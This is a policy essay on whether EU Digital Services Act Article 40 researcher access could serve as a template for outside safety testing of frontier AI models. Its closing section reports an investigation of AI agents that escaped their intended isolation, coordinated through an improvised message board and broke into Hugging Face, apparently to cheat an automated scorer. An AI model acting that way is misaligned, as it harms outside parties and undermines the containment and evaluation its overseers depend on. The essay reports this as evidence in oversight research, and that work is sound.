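# DSA Article 40 researcher access as a precedent for outside safety research on frontier AI models

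## What Article 40 requires, and what outside testing of AI models involves

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms, gives independent researchers a legal right to data held by the largest platforms and search engines. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them. These include X, TikTok and the shopping site AliExpress. Outsiders who want to test the most capable AI models mostly depend on the developer's consent. Article 40 is an obvious template for a legal right to test them, and there is already evidence of how it has worked in practice. How much of that evidence applies to AI depends on why researchers had problems with platforms and whether AI developers would present the same problems for the same reasons.

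### Why platforms came under a duty

For most of the 2010s, researchers studied social media through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a computer program request data in bulk. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) traces how this arrangement grew and collapsed. Companies had built most of the APIs for businesses, with public-interest research as a by-product, and could change or close them at any time. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Facebook restricted its main API so much that researchers had no systematic way to collect its data within the company's terms. Formal partnerships were little better. Through one of them, Social Science One, Facebook gave academics less useful data than it had promised, and production errors had left out half of the dataset.

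Mimizuka and colleagues call this condition "independence by permission", a phrase they borrow from Wagner, who analysed Meta's work with academics on the 2020 US election. A researcher who took no money from a platform could still need its consent to see any data. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dependence on goodwill and personal contacts. Researchers who collected data without permission faced legal uncertainty and risked retaliation.

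EU legislators responded by requiring companies to give researchers access. They gave their reasons in the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles in the Council of the EU's text of the law. Outsiders knew far less about these services than the companies did, and regulators, the public and the companies themselves needed research on the risks in order to reduce them.

The two best-known withdrawals came later, when Twitter ended free research access in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Neither can have caused the DSA, which dates from October 2022, but they removed the voluntary alternative just as the DSA's new right of access was arriving. Twitter's paid replacement cost $5,000 a month for a million posts. AI played a part in this,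 as Mimizuka and colleagues note that platforms grew more guarded once their users' posts became valuable for training language models.

### The two routes

Public-data access, under Article 40(12), covers what is already visible on the service, such as posts on public pages and their reaction and share counts. Researchers apply directly to the platform. The right matters because being able to read posts on a screen does not give researchers a million of them in a form they can analyse.

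Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request access to data that platforms do not make public. Examples in Ohme and Seiling's *Finally access how Article 40 DSA changes platform research in practice* include exposure logs (records of what the platform showed users), moderation records and recommendation metrics. Researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, and the coordinator in the country where the platform is established decides. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a reasoned request, a formal order that specifies the data and how researchers will access it. Applications opened on 29 October 2025, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

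| | Public-data access | Vetted-researcher access |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The platform | The Digital Services Coordinator where the platform is established |
| What researchers can ask for | Data visible on the platform's interface, in real time where technically possible | Data that may be non-public |
| Who is eligible | Researchers who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and show that they need it | The same, with two additions: affiliation to a research organisation and a commitment to publish results free of charge |
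| For what purpose | Detecting, identifying and understanding systemic risks in the EU | The same, and also assessing what the platform does to reduce those risks |

Applicants must be affiliated with a research organisation, which can be a university or, under the recitals, a civil society group that does scientific research in support of a public-interest mission. They do not have to be based in the EU, since only the risk under study has to be European. Applicants must first consider the lighter route, which Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes a precondition in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. It handles most requests because most of the large platforms have their EU seat in Ireland. Platforms can raise trade secrets and security as grounds for changing how they provide data, but under the recitals, commercial interests should not lead to refusal of data that a project needs.

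The most important difference between the routes, as a precedent for AI, is who decides which researchers get access. The company still screens applicants for public data, which Mimizuka and colleagues see as bringing back much of the old problem of needing its permission. The vetted route is the only one in which the company doesn't make the decision.

### Systemic risk in two laws

Both routes are open only to research on systemic risks, a phrase that means different things in platform law and AI law.

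The DSA lists systemic risks but does not define the term. Article 34(1) covers harms that may stem from the design, functioning or use of a very large service. They include the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights such as privacy and free expression, and damage to civic discourse, elections and public security. The list also covers harms connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Seiling and colleagues read the list as a minimum that can grow. They also report the complaint that the category is vague and that the companies do much of the interpreting. A study of whether a recommendation system steers teenagers towards videos about self-harm would clearly fall within it.

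The European Commission's *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it. Under Article 51, as reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Under the Commission's *Recital 111*, a model can also qualify as posing systemic risk through its reach in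 the EU market.

The DSA and the AI Act cover many of the same harms, including those to public security and fundamental rights, but their thresholds have almost nothing in common. The DSA's threshold is based on the number of users, while the AI Act's is based mainly on what a model can do, with computation as a proxy. A legislator who copied Article 40 with its user threshold would miss a highly capable model that has few customers or that its developer runs only in-house.

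### Testing a model from outside

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cut-off at one year behind the state of the art. An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities, failures or weak safeguards. Evaluators include private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, and public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

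An evaluator from outside a company may still not be independent of it. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on evaluators who work inside frontier companies. They ask that no frontier company own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it, and that no payment depend on the findings. These conditions are more specific than the DSA's "independent from commercial interests", but they may be more lenient, because they seem to allow a developer to pay a flat fee.

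Developers test their own models, but they also choose which tests to run and which results to publish. Brundage and colleagues liken this to companies "checking their own homework". A reader of a company's safety report cannot tell whether the company softened or left out a bad result. Firms in other industries open confidential records to financial auditors for much the same reason. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also argue that outsiders bring methods the developer may not have tried, so they can catch false negatives, cases in which a model has a dangerous ability that the tests missed.

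How much an evaluator can catch depends on how much of the model they can access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model queries and reads its responses. They might ask for a plan to break into a computer network, rephrase the request fifty times, and record how much of the plan the model produces.

Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the model, or some control over it. For example, log-probabilities show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word or word fragment. Suppose a model picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice question about handling a pathogen. From that answer alone, the evaluator would record a failure. The log-probabilities might show that the right option had a 40 per cent chance, which would otherwise take many repeated queries to establish.

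With white-box access, the evaluator can read and change the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), see its gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output), and retrain it towards an objective the evaluator chooses. After the same wrong answer, the evaluator could change the activations or retrain the model to see whether it then shows the missing knowledge.

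Charnock and colleagues count access to a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, as black-box access. They also count access to a model's raw written reasoning, since in both cases the evaluator still sees only output. Black-box access can therefore mean anything from using the product that any customer can buy to using a special version that no customer ever sees. How much an evaluator learns also depends on time and background information. Three days of white-box access may well reveal less than two months with a plain query interface and the developer's own test results.

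Deeper access also creates more risk for the developer. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or, in the worst case, work out parts of the model's design from its internals. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries can probably contain these risks. That seems reasonable, though so far the argument is largely by analogy.

### Which barriers should carry over

Researchers have met many barriers under Article 40, including opaque application forms, refusals and unusable data. Under a right of access to frontier models, a barrier should recur if its cause is also present at AI developers, but not if the cause is specific to platforms. Other barriers would be new because they arise from what AI models can do and have no real counterpart in platform data.

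A company that screens its own critics holds the material, has a stake in what outsiders find, and decides who gets in. The same is true of an AI developer that chooses its evaluators, so refusals should recur as a barrier wherever the developer keeps that decision. Privacy should be a smaller barrier for AI evaluators than for platform researchers. Data protection takes up so much of an application for platform data because that data is largely about people. An evaluator who writes the test questions and reads the model's answers need not handle anyone's personal data, so most of the privacy barrier should fall away, though it would return if the evaluator asked for records of users' conversations. Helpful-only models raise a barrier that platform data does not. Leaked social media posts can do real harm to the people in them, but they can't respond to requests for help with an attack. Evaluators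 have good reason to want a helpful-only model, but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a malicious evaluator could use one to help carry out a cyberattack.

This test depends on correctly identifying why a request was refused. A refusal can have several causes, such as a sincere worry about privacy and a dislike of scrutiny, and removing one leaves the others in place. The causes are also hard to identify from outside. Many of the researchers whom Mimizuka and colleagues interviewed had been refused without an adequate explanation.

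These predictions deserve less confidence than what has already been observed in outside testing of AI models. Brundage and colleagues found that developers who grant access to non-public information typically do so through one-off contracts, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often get query access only, and that those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the agreements the company signed with four assessors that November fall short of the pledge, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) includes the same assessment.

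These observations all come from voluntary arrangements. A private contract involves no regulator, no vetting queue and no formal order for a company to contest, so it provides no evidence of how those would work for frontier models. Claims about vetting delays or disputes over who counts as a researcher are predictions based on experience with platforms.

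## How a vetted-researcher request works, and what the first year produced

By mid-September 2026, more than ten months after applications for vetted-researcher access opened, no researcher had obtained data through it. Platforms had had little chance to object, because regulators had not yet approved a request. The first year therefore provides evidence mostly about how public bodies vet researchers, and very little about how companies respond once a regulator orders them to provide data.

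### From the portal to the first refusal

The delegated act, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), sets out the procedure. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe how the first half of it worked when they and a colleague, working at two Dutch universities, asked for TikTok data on Romania's 2024 presidential election. They were studying how hidden influencer marketing and political live streams may have given some candidates an unfair boost. Some of the posts they wanted were public but hard to get through TikTok's research API. They also asked for internal material, such as posts that users had reported and TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its rules.

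They filed on 28 October 2025, a day before the delegated act took effect. Applications go through a portal that the Commission runs for researchers, platforms and regulators, and every researcher needs an account. Each application can cover only one platform, so a study comparing TikTok with Instagram would need two applications, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, a set of answers for applicants.

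Article 8 of the delegated act lists what the application must contain. The team must show that it is eligible, describe the data it wants, explain why it needs that data for the period requested, and outline the research. It must also identify the risks to confidentiality, security and personal data, and explain how it will contain them. If the data concerns identifiable people, the team must give a legal basis for using it under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Seiling and colleagues expected the risk section to be the hardest part.

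The last item is a short summary of the topic, the platform and the data requested. If the request succeeds, the platform receives this summary but not necessarily the rest of the application. The Commission's first draft also required an abstract of the project. Researchers objected that platforms could tamper with the data if they knew what the researchers were looking for, and the Commission dropped the requirement.

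Applicants can file with the regulator in their own country or directly with the one where the platform has its EU seat. A home regulator checks that the documents are complete and can consult data-protection authorities or outside experts. It then sends its assessment to the regulator in the platform's country, with a note of how confident it is. It can't refuse a request, and it forwards even incomplete applications with a notice that documents are missing. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team filed with the Dutch regulator, whose assessment was a non-binding opinion. The whole procedure ran under Irish law because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland, although the team had expected Dutch administrative law to apply.

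The regulator in the platform's country of establishment, here Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, is the first body that can stop a request. It decides whether the applicants meet the seven conditions in Article 40(8) of the DSA. Section 187 of Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (Law Reform Commission, 2009) lets the regulator demand more information at any time before it decides and refuse applicants who do not satisfy it, but it must give its reasons.

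Goanta and Iamnitchi received the regulator's response on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days after filing. The regulator found that they had failed five of the seven conditions. They had not proved their affiliation, and they had written too little about their independence from commercial interests, their security arrangements, their need for this data over this period, and what they would publish in view of data protection. This implies that they met the other two conditions, on funding and on the link to a systemic risk, so the vagueness of "systemic risk" does not seem to have been the problem in this case.

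The finding on affiliation was about the language of the documents. The applicants worked full-time at universities, but their proof was not in English or Irish, the only languages in which Coimisiún na Meán assesses documents, and applying through the Dutch regulator had not solved the problem. The other findings seem more substantive. The team had written its security and data-management plans to the standard that had won its members research grants, but the Irish regulator required more.

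Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They now see the process as "an institutional application with a researcher's face", which a university's lawyers, security staff and data-protection officer should help prepare from the start. They also admit that they applied too early, before much of the official guidance existed. The regulator is partly responsible for that, because it published its guidance for applicants on 20 February, the day after the refusal, according to MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026).

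A refused team receives written reasons and can apply again, since there is no express limit on the number of applications.

### What the platform can contest

If the application had been approved, the regulator would have sent TikTok a reasoned request. Such a request sets the terms of access and its start and end dates, and includes the summary from the application. The regulator also publishes an overview of the request on the portal.

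The platform then has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend the request. The only grounds are that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. The platform must also propose an alternative. If it claims not to have the data, the regulator considers whether the data does not exist or something such as encryption blocks access, and whether the obstacle is permanent. If the objection is about security, the regulator weighs the likelihood and severity of the harm, and whether the terms of access already deal with it. The regulator has 15 days to decide. A platform cannot gain time by withholding information, because the regulator must then decide using the information it has.

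Neither ground allows a platform to argue that the study is badly designed or that the researchers are unqualified. A platform that thinks the researchers are not entitled to any data may have to go to court. The Irish law firm Matheson advises in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that the time to do so may be as soon as the reasoned request arrives, because Irish law sets tight deadlines for appeals.

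If the regulator rejects the amendment, the platform has five working days to ask for mediation, which the regulator can decline. If the regulator agrees, the two sides choose an independent mediator, the platform pays, and the researcher can take part only if the regulator invites them. Either side can end the mediation early. If mediation fails, the regulator's last decision stands, so a platform can use mediation to delay a request by about three months but not to veto it. Both sides can also go to court before, during or after mediation.

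Once access begins, the platform must supply the codebooks and other documents that researchers need to understand the data. It may not add its own rules on storage and deletion, or forbid standard analytical tools, unless the reasoned request allows this.

Under Article 40, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the regulator must end a researcher's access if it investigates and finds that they no longer meet the conditions. Information from third parties can prompt the investigation, and the wording doesn't exclude the platform as a source. The researcher has a right to respond before access ends. Someone who left their university for a job at a rival platform would presumably lose access this way.

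Adding a team member, or continuing for longer than the reasoned request allows, requires a new application and another 80-day wait.

### How long it can take

Seiling and colleagues add up the time limits to 175 working days, which they describe as close to nine months. That is slightly too long. The delegated act specifies working days for its own deadlines, but the two 15-day limits come from the DSA itself, which refers only to "days". The flow chart by Seiling and colleagues also gives them as plain days. If these are calendar days, as the contrast in wording suggests, the longest route looks like this:

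| Stage | Legal limit | Calendar days, before public holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators assess the application and decide | 80 working days | 112 |
| Platform asks for an amendment | 15 days | 15 |
| Regulator decides on the amendment | 15 days | 15 |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days | 7 |
| The two sides appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days | 28 |
| Mediation | 40 working days | 56 |
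| Total | 145 working days plus 30 days | 233 |

That comes to a little under eight months, or about eight once public holidays are included.

Article 7 of the delegated act lets the regulator of establishment take longer than 80 working days in "duly justified cases". The regulator has to tell the applicant why and set a new date, but the act does not limit how late that date can be. The Commission's examples of good reasons are transfers of data outside the EU and possible risks to the EU's security. The reasoned request then sets a separate date for the start of access, which the act does not limit either, and any court case would add more time.

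Seiling and colleagues value the timetable because researchers can plan around it and platforms cannot drag out the process indefinitely. It does limit delay by platforms, at least outside the courts, but researchers also depend on the regulator, whose first and longest deadline is the one that can be extended. An eight-month wait may be bearable for a study of a past election, but it would make access useless to an evaluator who wanted to test an AI model before its release.

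### Why so much depends on Ireland

In 2025, Ireland's regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and Google Search. Its share of the applications is probably larger, because researchers have mostly asked for data from social media platforms. The number of designated services has since grown to 28, after ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox were added, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

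Home regulators are supposed to reduce the workload of the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. It encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their home regulators, which Seiling and colleagues describe as a buffer. The relief is limited because the Irish regulator still has to make its own full assessment, and both assessments have to fit into the same 80 working days. Researchers outside the EU have no home regulator, so their applications reach Ireland without an earlier check.

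The workload was predictable, since 116 researchers had answered the Irish regulator's survey about their needs and readiness for the new route in the second quarter of 2025. Yet the regulator's job notice for a fixed-term post working on vetted researchers (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025) had a closing date of 13 January 2026. By then, the first researchers' applications were well over halfway through their 80 days.

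The decisions would be hard even with more staff. Matheson points out that the regulator has to judge a company's claims about confidentiality and security, and also whether a piece of research contributes to the understanding of systemic risks. The decisions involve copyright law and the GDPR as well as the DSA. The regulator also has to supervise the researchers after they get the data, which Matheson considers unusual. It has reason to be careful, because a mistaken approval could lead to a data leak or a lawsuit from a very large company, while a mistaken refusal mostly harms the researchers.

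A law on frontier models could drop the DSA's rule that the regulator in the country where the company has its seat decides on requests. That change would not necessarily eliminate the queue, because a single central regulator would also receive every request.

### What the pilots had already found

Two trial runs had exposed many of these problems before the portal opened. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a research network on disinformation, began one of them in October 2023. *Report on the EDMO DSA Data Access Pilot* (Tromble and de Vreese, 2024) describes how researchers in France and the Netherlands prepared two mock requests, one for Meta data and one for TikTok data. The regulators and data-protection authorities of both countries and Ireland took part.

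The organisers had made it easier than a real application. Both companies had agreed in advance which datasets they would provide, and had given the researchers codebooks describing them. Meta offered pseudonymised data on how individual users had seen and reacted to Facebook posts that linked to outside websites. TikTok offered user reports about content and data on how it had responded. A French data centre was to host both datasets so that the researchers could analyse them remotely.

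Outside experts and the French and Dutch regulators all gave favourable opinions. Then the process stalled. The data-protection authorities were short of capacity, and the Irish regulator had staff changes and other timing problems. It never issued the mock reasoned requests the organisers had planned.

The researchers got access to the Meta data for 90 days. Meta had first offered 30 days, citing its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, but later acknowledged that the settlement did not dictate this limit. Even 90 days was too short for the planned analyses, and the checks the researchers managed to run suggested that some data was missing.

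The researchers never got access to the TikTok data. TikTok wanted a contract directly with them, and they negotiated over security duties, responsibility for data breaches, and what would happen if an analysis revealed sensitive facts about users. At least one researcher was not comfortable signing. Meta had not asked for such a contract and relied on its agreement with the data centre, but it refused to show that agreement to the researchers or to EDMO.

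The final delegated act should prevent some of these disputes, because the regulator now sets the legal terms and platforms may not add their own conditions on how researchers manage the data. But Matheson still lists signing agreements among the steps at the point of access. If a university and a platform cannot agree on who pays for a data breach, access could still stall at that step, even after a favourable decision.

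The pilot also ran into what its participants called a "chicken and egg" problem, because researchers have to assess the risks of data before they know what it looks like. For example, they might ask for users' ages as estimated by the platform, expecting exact birth years, and propose strict safeguards because exact ages make people easier to identify. But the platform may hold only broad bands, such as 18 to 34, which would need lighter safeguards. Data that seemed harmless may also turn out to reveal something sensitive. Even with the codebooks, the researchers in the pilot could not finish a standard data-protection assessment, because they did not know how many people the datasets would cover.

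Tromble and de Vreese recommended that platforms publish inventories of their data, and that regulators approve researchers on the best information available and let researchers revise their safeguards later. Platforms are now legally required to publish the inventories, as data catalogues, but these have not helped much so far. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports on a keynote by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social-science institute, in which the catalogues came across as underdeveloped and superficial.

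The second recommendation largely failed. A platform can ask for changes to a reasoned request once the regulator has issued it, but the rules contain no express procedure for a researcher to do the same. This makes it very important to get the application right the first time. It may also explain part of the Irish refusal, since two of the five findings concerned security and the justification for the data, which are difficult to write about in detail without having seen the data.

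The European Research Council supported the other pilot, which ran for 18 months and involved the Commission, national regulators and meetings with major platforms. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a commentary on the early implementation of Article 40 that draws on this pilot, identifies conflicting incentives, a severe imbalance between platforms and universities, and operational bottlenecks as obstacles. It recommends simpler procedures and funding for independent research infrastructure. Two members of Goanta and Iamnitchi's team had taken part in this pilot and discussed the Article 40 procedures at length there. The team still failed five of the seven conditions, so a first-time applicant without that experience would probably not have done better.

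### Applications and approvals since October 2025

By 19 May 2026, the national regulators had received 49 applications in total, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable*. Most were for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, the transparency of advertising and AI features. The regulators gave the figure at a meeting with the platforms, where the Commission said guidance for researchers was still being prepared.

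In June, Matheson reported that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to issue a reasoned request, and mentioned one reported refusal. That was presumably Goanta and Iamnitchi's, the only refusal that applicants have described in public. There may be others, because refused researchers have little reason to publicize it. According to Bruns's 16 September write-up of Weller's keynote, none of the national regulators had approved anyone, and they were going through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval.

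An application filed on 19 May would have reached its 80th working day by about 10 September, so the ordinary deadline had passed for all 49 by the time of Weller's talk. For each application that had not been withdrawn, a regulator had refused it, extended the deadline or missed the deadline. The rounds of questions suggest that extensions were common, though no public count supports this.

One published claim contradicts Weller's account. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, published by Tech Policy Press on 4 September 2026, describes the non-profit AlgorithmWatch as already using vetted access. AlgorithmWatch is studying whether AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, take readers away from news sites.

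AlgorithmWatch reports in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* that it sent a data request to the German regulator in the first week of the new rules. It asked how many people still visit websites after a search, and how many stay on Google and read the AI Overview. Its press release at the time also referred to "requesting data from Google". The German regulator could not have granted the request, because Ireland decides on requests concerning Google Search.

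The article most likely treated a pending request as access. Twelve days after it appeared, Weller still reported no approvals. An approval should also be easy to spot, because the regulator has to publish an overview of every reasoned request. Weller's remarks don't cover the last six weeks of the first year, so a first approval could have come then.

AlgorithmWatch's request about AI Overviews was its second. It filed the first on 17 February 2024, the day the vetted route was supposed to open, for research on chatbots before that year's European Parliament elections. The delegated act took effect 20 months later, long after the vote.

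## How outsiders reach frontier models today, and what has been proposed

Outside researchers reach frontier models as customers, grant-holders, invited testers or government staff, and in nearly every case the developer decides who gets access. There is no public portal like the one the Commission runs for platform data, and no regulator rules on applications. Most proposals for changing this would give outsiders much deeper access, but they are written for outsiders other than the kind of researchers Article 40 serves.

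### Researchers, evaluators and auditors

The term "third-party scrutiny" often covers three different jobs. An independent researcher chooses what to study, which may be something the company doesn't want studied. An evaluator tests a model by arrangement with its developer, usually for dangers they agreed on beforehand. An auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety policies or the law.

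Suppose a new model might help someone break into a hospital's network. An evaluator would try to get the model to do this before release and report how far it got. An auditor would check whether the company ran the tests it had promised and acted on the results. A researcher might study a question nobody had asked the other two to examine, such as whether the model gives hospital staff bad security advice when they write in Polish.

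Article 40 of the DSA is for researchers. Auditors are covered separately by Article 37, which requires large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. People confuse the roles partly because one organisation can switch between them. The difference matters for AI because a developer could give evaluators and auditors everything they ask for and still leave researchers with only the public product.

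### Access that developers offer now

| Route | Who chooses the outsider | What the outsider gets | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid use | Nobody, as long as the customer accepts the terms | Released models with their safeguards on | The developer, by closing the account |
| Free credits | The developer | The same models, free up to a limit | The developer, and the credits expire |
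| Invited testing before release | The developer | An unreleased model, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Depends on a contract that is rarely public |
| Testing by a government institute | The government picks the testers, and the developer agrees to let them in | Unreleased and released models | The developer, where access is voluntary |
| Restricted models | The developer | A model that the general public cannot use | The developer |

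Researchers have the most freedom when they pay for access, because nobody vets their projects. An organisation can open an account with Anthropic, subject to the company's commercial terms (*How can I access the Claude API?*). Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a Mozilla Foundation-supported report for the consultancy AWO, recommend using the ordinary interface to test the safety of a released model. A company might otherwise serve researchers a slightly different model from the one the public uses.

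However, the researcher can only test the whole product. If a chatbot won't explain how to culture a pathogen, the model may lack the information, it may have been trained to refuse, or a filter may have blocked the question before it reached the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that query limits can also leave too few answers for a statistically sound result. And the developer can close the account. Harrington and Vermeulen list suspensions of researchers' accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly deleted the accounts of people testing whether its image generator would reproduce copyrighted material.

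One event in their survey, held at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, avoided most of these problems. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere provided models on secured laptops, with high query limits and an exemption from the usual moderation. The event was open to anyone, and 2,244 people took part. But a conference event could not support a research programme.

According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, people at universities, other research organisations and non-profits can apply for up to $1,000 in free API credits, to use over 12 months on any publicly available model. OpenAI invites work on misuse, fairness and how its models work internally, but the credits don't give access to model internals. Recipients must still follow the usage policy, and researchers who lose their accounts over safety work can appeal through the company's help centre.

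The other two large developers have similar schemes. Anthropic offers free credits for research on AI safety and alignment (getting models to pursue the goals people intend), but rules out access to non-public or experimental models. When Harrington and Vermeulen looked at that programme in 2024, it also offered $1,000, with no exemption from the usage policy and no option to fine-tune (further train) a model. Google had no programme at the time, but faculty, staff and PhD students can now apply for credits and higher query limits through its *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*.

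Harrington and Vermeulen worry mainly that such programmes influence what gets studied. Applicants have to describe their plans, so a company can favour work that matches its own priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. In some programmes, the company sets the agenda openly. Since early 2025, Anthropic has funded and mentored more than 200 fellows to work on its own highest-priority safety questions, and over 65 per cent of them have published. It also runs private bug bounties, which reward people for finding vulnerabilities in its models. Anthropic chooses the questions in both cases, though the work may well produce useful safety research.

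Much larger schemes give scientists the models as tools. OpenAI plans to offer 100,000 researchers free use of ChatGPT's advanced features as part of a $250 million initiative, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). High demand led the company to start a waiting list in August while it reviewed more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 places, according to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). Grants approved since mid-November include ChatGPT Plus, an ordinary consumer subscription, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) offers eligible research groups free standard places.

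A biologist can use these offers to analyse proteins, but they provide no more insight into ChatGPT or Claude than any subscription does. Anthropic gives free credits for scientific projects, particularly in biology. Under the programme's official rules, recipients must take part in surveys and interviews, which Anthropic may analyse for its own research.

Only one of the schemes that Harrington and Vermeulen describe had a public body choose the researchers. Under this US pilot, called the National AI Research Resource, people applied to the National Science Foundation for models and computing power that companies had donated. OpenAI gave up to $1.25 million in credits, including $1 million for work on safety, evaluations and social effects. Anthropic supported ten researchers on climate-related projects and excluded research on Claude itself. The pilot is the closest AI has come to the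 vetted route under Article 40, but companies could still choose the subject of the research, and a legislator would need to close that gap.

### Testing by invitation and by governments

Outside testers who start before release can find a danger while the developer still has time to act on it. In the early programmes, developers chose testers largely by field. OpenAI invited 50 outsiders to test GPT-4 before its release, and later acknowledged that it had favoured English-speaking academics from the US, Canada and the UK. Anthropic brought in a biosecurity firm, Gryphon Scientific. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research now do much of this work, under contracts whose terms rarely become public, as Brundage and colleagues note.

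The outside evaluator METR's policy is to take no payment from developers for independent assessments, though it accepts free credits for running tests. It still depends on developers for access, and has no right to return if a company stops inviting it.

Government institutes don't depend on developers for money or staff. The experts who chaired the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice cite the UK's AI Security Institute as a model for recruitment. It pays unusually high salaries for government and has attracted staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the chairs also point out that it has no regulation to enforce. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen reported that the institute could not get the pre-release access to models that companies had promised. It has since tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its US counterpart, now called the Center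 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also started from voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

An institute can ask harder questions than an evaluator who depends on being invited back. But it can't replace independent researchers, because no single body has expertise in every field, and Harrington and Vermeulen warn that relying on one body would create a bottleneck.

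Developers also restrict some models to organisations they approve. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, which should help people who defend networks or develop medicines. A group that studies how models manipulate people would have no obvious way to get access, even if it had an equally good reason to use the model with fewer safeguards.

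### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a set of hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Within weeks, OpenAI let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had contacted one another through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

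The investigators were two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and saw far more than evaluators normally do. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers.

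But they could not query the main model, an internal research model that made up about 95 per cent of the attackers. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems, so it had to request datasets and rely on the company to compile them.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team reported that this left gaps, OpenAI invited it back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. These overlapped with the first set. The team then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors, and concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Researchers who receive platform data also don't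 know what is missing, and many would have no way to run such a check.

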